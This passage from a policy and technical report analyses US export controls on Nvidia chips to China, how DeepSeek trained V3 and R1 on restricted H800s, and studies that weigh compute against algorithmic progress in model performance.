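The H800 was still a good chip for training. It was worse than the H100 only in its links to other chips, and how much this slowed training depended on how well engineers arranged the work. The background section estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a thousand chips would take 17 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese training on H800s, it would take about 20 to 45 days. That is a serious delay, but a lab could reduce it with better software, as DeepSeek later did.

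The H20 lost arithmetic speed, which software cannot restore. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the H20 is about 6.7 times slower than both. At 40 per cent utilisation, a thousand H20s would need about 114 days for the 17-day run. The true figure might be lower, because the H20's memory and links are fast for its processing speed and should keep it busier. Even at 60 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 76 days.

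A lab could instead buy 6,700 H20s and finish in 17 days, if it could coordinate that many chips equally well. Each H20 was cheaper, but Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the H200 offers about twice as much TPP per dollar, so the same total TPP would cost roughly twice as much in H20s, before the extra servers and networking. The 2023 rule made large training runs slower and more expensive, but a lab with enough money and H20s could still complete them.

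The H20 could be better than the H100 for inference, where memory matters most. Its memory is about a fifth faster and holds 96 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80. Running the same 70-billion-parameter model, which occupies 140 gigabytes, takes two chips of either kind. Two H20s would fetch all the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, and two H100s in about 21. After loading the model, the H20s would have 52 gigabytes left for users' key-value caches, and the H100s would have 20. If each conversation needs 8 gigabytes, the H20s would have room for six conversations and the H100s for two.

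The advantage shrinks as more people use the model at once. With smaller caches, and at the peak speeds in the table, about 37 simultaneous users would fully occupy the H20's arithmetic units, compared with about 295 for the H100. Beyond about 37, extra users slow the H20 down, while the H100 still has spare arithmetic capacity. The H20 is also slow at reading long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It suits a service that generates long answers for a moderate number of users on each group of chips. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of generation, so the H20 was useful for some model development too.

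BIS had designed the 2023 limits around training, and neither TPP nor density measures memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider this a gap because AI depends heavily on memory size and bandwidth. They found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Under a fixed TPP limit, Chinese buyers of chips like the H20 would therefore fall behind quickly in training but more slowly in inference.

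### December 2024: memory and chipmaking tools

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory but left finished AI chips that contain them under the old limits. BIS justified the restriction in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The law firm Thompson Hine also describes high-bandwidth memory as critical to training and inference at scale.

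The limit, again a density, applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory built to the HBM2 standard, then eight years old, generally seems to remain exportable, while HBM2E and later standards generally require a licence. BIS made an exception for some sales to American and allied companies operating in China.

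The H20 kept its fast memory, because the new limit does not cover memory packaged with a processor. The limit hurt Chinese chip designers. Even if they could get a fast processor made, they now had to find high-bandwidth memory to put beside it, and Chinese memory makers were still behind the leading foreign suppliers. This made it harder for AI labs to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, especially for inference.

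BIS also tightened the controls on making the processors. It listed 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Most of the 140 were in China. BIS confirmed that a licence key for software, such as the specialised programs engineers use to design chips, needs the same permission as the software it unlocks.

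Equipment from other countries was the hardest to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines made with American technology or containing chips that depended on it. It added two more foreign direct product rules, one for certain advanced tools bound for China and one for a broader range of tools bound for particular companies on the Entity List. American equipment is so common in chip factories that BIS presumes every chip in the world has passed through at least one American machine, so a foreign-made tool that contains even a single chip may fall under US law. BIS largely exempted countries that could impose similar controls themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands, both major suppliers of these tools.

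### Objections and replies

Advance notice of a restriction gives buyers time to stockpile. Companies complained that the 2022 controls had taken effect almost immediately and asked for longer delays. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. But it later allowed about a month before the 2023 chip rule took effect, and gave sellers four weeks to comply with the 2024 memory limits after announcing them. The rules also let Chinese companies keep the chips they had already received. The 2022 rule allowed repairs and software updates for legally exported chips, except those in supercomputers. Chinese companies could still train models on the H800s they had bought before the ban.

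A related problem is that chip designers can build to any published limit. Nvidia exploited the link test in the 2022 rule with its H800, and its H20 came within 32 points of the 2023 threshold. The H800 had all of the H100's 16-bit speed, while the H20 had less than a sixth of it. Nvidia could still design chips to the limit after the 2023 revision, but the revision made those chips much worse for training.

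American companies also stood to lose sales. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that revenue from China funds these companies' research, which helps them stay ahead of Chinese and other foreign competitors. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it had kept the controls narrow to protect civilian trade, and that national security had to come first. It did not estimate the lost revenue, so it remained unclear from the reply whether the controls would weaken the companies whose lead they were supposed to protect. Nvidia kept some of its Chinese business by selling the A800, H800 and H20.

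Another commenter warned that China might retaliate with its own restrictions. BIS said that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. After the December 2024 rules, China announced a ban in principle on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and other products. It also planned stricter reviews of graphite exports (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

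Critics also doubted that the controls would have much effect on China's armed forces, whose systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons but said that the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, need better chips, as do the supercomputers that help design them. The same critics expected China to develop advanced chips of its own eventually, at high cost and more slowly. But a delay would itself give the United States the larger lead that Sullivan wanted.

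The controls could also speed up Chinese chipmaking by leading buyers of American products to turn to domestic suppliers. One commenter on the 2022 rule said it had already given China's materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to fill the gaps, and promised to monitor them and adjust the controls. By December 2024, it was reporting that China had responded to the restrictions by building more facilities and funding its own makers of chipmaking equipment. It also noted that Chinese leaders had sought a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, so the controls cannot account for the whole effort. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the gap in chip performance created by the controls will last. They compare the controls to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology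 from rivals in the United States and continental Europe.

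## 2024 to January 2025: DeepSeek-V3 and training on restricted chips

In December 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that scored about as well on many tests as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the chips with slowed links between chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the training in detail, including how the lab's engineers worked around the H800's limits.

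DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the US controls began, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek was therefore well supplied with chips for a Chinese company, though still short of them by American standards.

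### Mixture-of-experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter for every token. Most of V3's parameters are in experts, small networks that work side by side within a layer. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 each have one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others. A router scores how well each of the 256 suits the token and picks the best eight. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

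Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper from DeepSeek, compared the model with two dense ones, from Alibaba and Meta:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training operations per token | Key-value cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 250 billion | 70 kilobytes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 kilobytes |
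| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 kilobytes |

V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that Llama does. It also needs less than Qwen, although Qwen has only about a ninth of V3's total parameters.

The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too much work to a few experts, their chips fall behind while the rest wait. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a small bonus for each expert that affects whether the router picks it but not how much its output counts. After each training step, the program lowered the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones.

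Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. DeepSeek's smallest installation for generating V3's answers had 320 H800s. The design also creates a lot of traffic between chips, which is a drawback on the H800 because it has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. Saving arithmetic still made sense for DeepSeek because it had few chips, and its other techniques reduced the memory and communication needed.

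### A smaller key-value cache

Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, which work in parallel. With standard attention, each head would add a key and a value, each a list of 128 numbers, to the key-value cache for every token. That makes 32,768 numbers per token per layer.

V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can recover what all the heads need, and 64 more numbers that carry the token's position. At two bytes per number, this gives:

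(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

DeepSeek-V3 uses a method called multi-head latent attention to shrink the cache it keeps in memory during a conversation. The cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 0.56 gigabytes, compared with 4.1 for Llama 3.1 405B, which already uses a common method of shrinking it. DeepSeek reports that multi-head latent attention performs about as well as standard attention. The smaller cache mainly helps inference, where memory is the bottleneck.

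Another technique produces more text from each fetch from memory. A small extra module predicts the token after next, and the main model checks the prediction while it works on the next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions are right, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were usual. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the time to send, and the H800 can in theory process twice as many per second. TPP, the measure of chip performance in the US rules, already accounts for bit length, so the switch does not change a chip's TPP.

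8-bit numbers are imprecise because 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Training programs usually scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits the format, so a single extreme value pushes most of the others towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled numbers in small groups, each containing 128 intermediate results or a 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an extreme value affected only its own group.

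The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To reduce this error, DeepSeek's engineers moved the running total to more precise circuits on the same chip after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in 16 or 32 bits.

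To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, once with 8-bit arithmetic and once with 16-bit. The losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent, or about 0.005 at a loss of 2. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model like Chinchilla would need roughly 14 per cent more compute to make up a difference of 0.005. So even in the worst case, 8-bit training saves time overall if it speeds up the work by more than that.

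### Working around slow links

Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight H800s, which communicate over NVLink, the connection that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Chips in different servers communicate over an InfiniBand network that carries only about a quarter as much data per chip.

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data had to travel to its experts and back in almost every layer. These transfers took about as long as the arithmetic. If the chips had waited for each transfer to finish before doing the arithmetic, they would have been idle about half the time.

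To limit the time lost to communication, DeepSeek's engineers used a schedule called DualPipe, in which each chip handles the forward pass for one batch of text and the backward pass for another. While data for one batch is travelling, the chip computes on the other. DeepSeek says nearly all communication overlaps with computation this way. However, the chips must hold two copies of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handle messages instead of arithmetic.

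DeepSeek also changed the model itself. The router sends each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. The engineers also avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips during training, a common method that depends heavily on NVLink. The export rule was only part of the reason for this design, because traffic between servers would have been a bottleneck on H100s too.

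### Checking the compute

The 6ND rule, with only the parameters that each token uses, gives V3's training compute:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported that the full training took 2.788 million H800-hours, including 2.664 million for the main run on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main run therefore took 9.6 billion chip-seconds, and each chip sustained about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak.

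Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, including attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. Their count raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the speed per chip to 3.86 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 39 per cent of the peak. Their paper separately reports a speed of 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a rate of 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, the same time 2,048 chips need to supply 2.664 million chip-hours.

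The figures are consistent, but they all come from DeepSeek, and outsiders can verify only the parameter count, by examining the released model. The reported numbers of tokens and hours are plausible. A utilisation of 35 to 39 per cent is at or just above the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese training on H800s, and 8-bit arithmetic helps explain why it is so high. Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice its 16-bit peak, utilisation was only about 20 per cent.

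Some people suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used H100s, which American law never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. CSIS points out that a company that had used banned chips would have a reason to hide it. But it also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argues that many of DeepSeek's techniques are best suited to chips with slow links between them. This is good evidence that V3 ran on H800s, though it reveals little about which other chips DeepSeek owned.

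### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek arrived at its widely quoted cost by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With the rents of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use, the total would be $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Either way, it covers only one successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries.

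The test of 8-bit arithmetic gives an idea of how much compute experiments use. The larger of the two test models was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which takes 155 billion operations per token. Training it twice for a single comparison, on a trillion tokens each time, would take about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 per cent of V3's main run. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of compute spending on research and development. If the same held for V3, that spending would total roughly $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek did not give the actual figure in its account of the model.

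Buying the chips costs much more than renting them for two months. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm cited by CSIS, estimated from anonymous industry sources that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. It estimated their server spending at $1.63 billion, or about $27,000 per chip. At that average, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $56 million, ten times the quoted price of the training run. But DeepSeek could use the chips again for other models, so counting the full $56 million as V3's cost would also be wrong.

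V3 also benefited from other models whose training costs are not counted in its own. In post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from an early version of its reasoning model R1, a method called distillation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's web text also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they say that DeepSeek did not add these on purpose.

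### R1 and longer answers

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek built from V3's base version with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known solution, and for code, it ran a set of tests. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how its reward compared with the rest of its group:

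advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

PPO, the most common earlier method, uses a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. DeepSeek's method omits that model, which saves memory and computation.

A first version, R1-Zero, learned only in this way. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, although nobody had instructed it to write longer ones. R1 went through further stages, partly because R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024.

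Training R1-Zero took a lot of inference. The model generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking the answers took so long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such tasks.

Using R1 also takes more inference. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek used in a later stage of R1's training averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the general ones about 1,400. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like V3 could write at most 67 tokens per second on a network like DeepSeek's, because data has to travel to the experts and back in every layer. On a rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which have much faster links, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. A 6,100-token answer would therefore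 take at least 91 seconds on DeepSeek's network and 5 on the GB200 rack. Real systems are slower, though guessing the token after next speeds up both. The H20 has fast memory and links, so it was better suited to reasoning models than to ordinary training.

### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

A month before V3, the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, another open-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters for each token. Tencent reported a score of 88.4 on MMLU, an exam-style test, compared with 85.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent trained the model on H20s and that better software had therefore undermined the export controls. If Tencent did use H20s, Hunyuan-Large would be stronger evidence for this than V3, because the H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed.

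Gupta and colleagues have weak evidence that Tencent used H20s for training. They say that Tencent's README, the guide published with the code, names the H20 as the training chip. But a November 2024 copy of the guide, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, mentions H20s in connection with fine-tuning, which means adapting the finished model with a little extra training. Tencent had tested this on H20s and needed at least 32 of them to adjust all the parameters. The guide also says that running the model takes 16 H800s or H20s. Neither statement shows which chips Tencent used for the original training. Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in the code, but these only narrowed the choice to Nvidia data-centre chips from the A100 onwards, which include the H800 and H100.

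A developer could have trained such a model on H20s. At the same utilisation, V3's main run would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, or 54 days on 13,700. A company the size of Tencent could afford 13,700 H20s, but it would be buying extra chips as well as relying on better software. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which greatly understates how much slower it is for training.

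The methods that Gupta and colleagues describe were also in wide use. Tencent used DeepSpeed, a software library from Microsoft, to split the model's parameters and other data used in training across chips, and it trained in a 16-bit number format that Google had introduced. To save memory during inference, it halved the key-value cache by letting layers share parts of it. Gupta and colleagues themselves note that American university labs, which are also short of chips, use similar methods.

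### The dispute over what V3 showed

The public took notice of DeepSeek when it released R1. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day but later recovered most of it. Some commentators called DeepSeek's results propaganda. CSIS rejects this because researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the results.

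Many commentators concluded that strong AI no longer required huge numbers of advanced chips, and that the export controls had failed. The numbers partly support this. DeepSeek came close to the best American models of mid-2024 with 2,048 chips, about an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). On the same 14.8 trillion tokens, Llama would have needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10^24 for V3. Controls that make very large clusters hard to build cannot stop a lab from reaching a given level of capability once better methods make it possible with a small cluster.

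DeepSeek's efficiency gains do not make compute less valuable. DeepSeek published its methods, so a rival with ten times the chips could use the same methods to train a better model. CSIS quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies put efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models. DeepSeek also wanted more hardware. V3 took about 60 per cent more arithmetic per token than V2, and Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand.

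According to CSIS, V3's low cost fitted a long-standing trend, and the surprising part was that a Chinese lab had achieved it. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that better methods improve efficiency about threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance should have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 in the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3. V3 actually used a tenth of the compute per token, an improvement that should have taken about two years.

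V3 was well ahead of the trend compared with Llama, but this comparison overstates DeepSeek's lead because most of the tenfold difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense model. Mixture-of-experts was already well known by then; Google researchers had published a large mixture-of-experts model, GShard, several years earlier. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be fairer comparisons, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how much compute they used. CSIS's explanation is therefore plausible, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

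V3 is also a poor test of the controls in force when it came out, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China before October 2023. CSIS reports that officials knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the first rule, but did not ban them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that period exceeded $9 billion, including some chips that few customers used for AI. Labs that had already bought H800s would be affected by the 2023 rule mainly when they needed to expand or replace their clusters.

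## 2025 and 2026: how much of performance comes from compute and how much from technique

DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth of the compute that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have used on the same text, but a single model is weak evidence about the whole industry. Two teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since tried to separate the effects of compute and technique more generally. One compared hundreds of released models, and the other trained small models with old and new methods to see how much compute each method saved. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for improvements in technique that let a model reach the same performance with less compute.

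### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each, they recorded the training compute, calculated with the 6ND rule, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

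Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left-hand side, the log-odds, keeps rising where a percentage would flatten out near 100. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures techniques that everyone could use. The developer term captures how much better a company does than others with the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

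Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. Dividing any other term by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. For example, the last period's term is 0.69 higher than the first's, so better shared techniques had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. The developer accounts for 14 per cent and the release date for less, leaving nearly half unexplained. The paper's best-known figure, that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, refers only to the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues divided the scores of the best models from the first and last periods among the terms of the equation. Compute's share was 77 per cent for the earlier model, Meta's Llama 2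 70B, and 88 per cent for the later one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

They also divided up the improvement from one model to another, in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared techniques | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

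The right-hand column compares the first model from a large developer to score at least 15 per cent with the smallest later model to do so. The compute needed fell 50-fold, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Technique therefore mattered most for reaching a level that larger models had already reached. Technique also varied a lot between developers. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom.

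### What the regression cannot show

The equation describes a correlation. Companies that buy the most compute probably also hire more researchers and collect better text, and the regression may attribute some of that benefit to compute. It covers only models that companies chose to release and the compute used in their final training runs. It may also understate the effect of compute, because the developer term includes the benefit of training on a stronger model's answers but the stronger model's own compute isn't counted. There were also far fewer than 809 separate training runs, because 770 of the models on the main leaderboard derive from 211 base models.

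Some of the compute figures look wrong. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that much training would have occupied OpenAI's entire end-of-2025 fleet, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, for 68 days, but OpenAI had already released the model by March 2025. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient in the table. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, though, compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

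The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 matters more for Chinese labs. In a version of the analysis without the outside estimates, V3 is the best model of the last period, with 10^25.8 FLOP of compute. That figure comes from applying the 6ND rule to all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion that each token uses gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. V3 scored 73.2 per cent and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 per cent, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. With the lower compute figure, and the same gain of 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, compute accounts for about 0.5 of that difference and technique for the rest. Overcounting V3's compute probably also makes DeepSeek's efficiency factor of 2.3 too low. These numbers are rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the 0.79, but they suggest that OpenAI reached its score mainly through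 compute and DeepSeek mainly through technique.

The equation also assumes that a better technique multiplies compute by the same factor in small models and large ones. When Mertens and colleagues fitted it separately to the main developers' larger and smaller models, shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 51 for the larger models and 1.7 for the smaller ones. Each group has only 61 models, and the estimate for the smaller ones is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A direct test of whether the effect of compute changed over time also found no significant change. Still, the difference between larger and smaller models is in the same direction as the one the other MIT team found by experiment.

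### Techniques that pay more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

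The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. To reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum possible, transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did. To reach 2.5 above it, they needed only a twenty-ninth. The advantage grows because a transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

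| Improvement | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
| All the others, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The gains from transformers and from Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data both depend on scale. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain from technique, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law predicts for a decade.

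The curves extend far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 figure. A small error in the LSTM slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

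If the result holds, a lab with few chips gains less from a new technique than a lab with many. The lab with fewer chips is also less likely to discover one, because a method that helps at large scale may appear to do little, or even to hurt performance, in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress.

This is less discouraging for the leading Chinese labs than it sounds. V3's main run used about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 model in the calculation, so DeepSeek is small only compared with the largest American labs. Chinese labs already have transformers and the Chinchilla law, so the way those gains arose doesn't put them at a disadvantage now. Their prospects depend on whether the gains from the next techniques also grow with compute. The study's figures imply that the advantage of transformers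 over LSTMs roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new technique did the same, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about half the leader's gain.

Some companies have done very well with little compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in loss on unseen text, but was trained with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for around $0.5 million. Magic had concentrated on code and AI research at the expense of subjects such as local news. It attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model, the training method and the data. It also found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones, which agrees with the MIT experiments.

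### How fast technique improves

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from about twofold to more than threefold a year. One of the lower estimates comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 on text collections from different years in the same period, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Switching to newer text improved performance as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to newer designs as much as using 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44-fold.

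| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Results of many published models | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Experiments extended to large scale, without better data | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Exam scores of released models | about 3.5-fold |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy test questions, small models, including better data | about 1.9-fold |

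The last two yearly figures are calculated from the totals, using the midpoint of each period for Mertens and colleagues. Their figure is the least steady, because shared technique improved nearly eightfold between the first and second periods but not at all between the second and third. The average therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they leave out the switch to transformers, the largest gain in the MIT experiments. Those experiments leave out better training text, the largest gain for Patel and Han. Training a model on questions similar to those in an exam can also raise its score while barely affecting its loss on ordinary text. When researchers compare published models instead of running experiments, the newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed.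 Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for the difference in size would reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten.

The choice of baseline can determine whether technique appears to improve. In a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, only because the models are getting larger. Their advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays at about twofold, so the same models show no progress against that baseline.

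Patel and Han also warn against treating saved compute as the only benefit of better designs. Many improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and their benefit would hardly show in a small one. Carefully selecting training text may help small models more, because a large model can learn from the good text despite some bad text. A lab with limited chips would therefore gain most from better data if it trained small models. The benefit is harder to predict for a model as large as V3.

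### From a compute gap to a time lag

A rate of progress makes it possible to express a shortage of chips as a delay. Suppose that the leading lab's compute grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.1-fold that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and that technique improves threefold. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows twelvefold a year. A lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute is where the leader was t years ago, when:

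12^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

A lab with a hundredth of the compute would be 22 months behind, only twice as far as a lab with a tenth. The exact rate of progress in technique makes little difference. If technique improves 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold, the lab with a tenth of the compute trails by 13 months instead of 11.

The calculation assumes that both labs' compute grows at the same rate, that new techniques reach both at once, and that a technique gives the same gain at any scale. The table changes one assumption at a time and again shows how long ago the leader had the smaller lab's current effective compute.

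| Case | Gap in effective compute | Lag |
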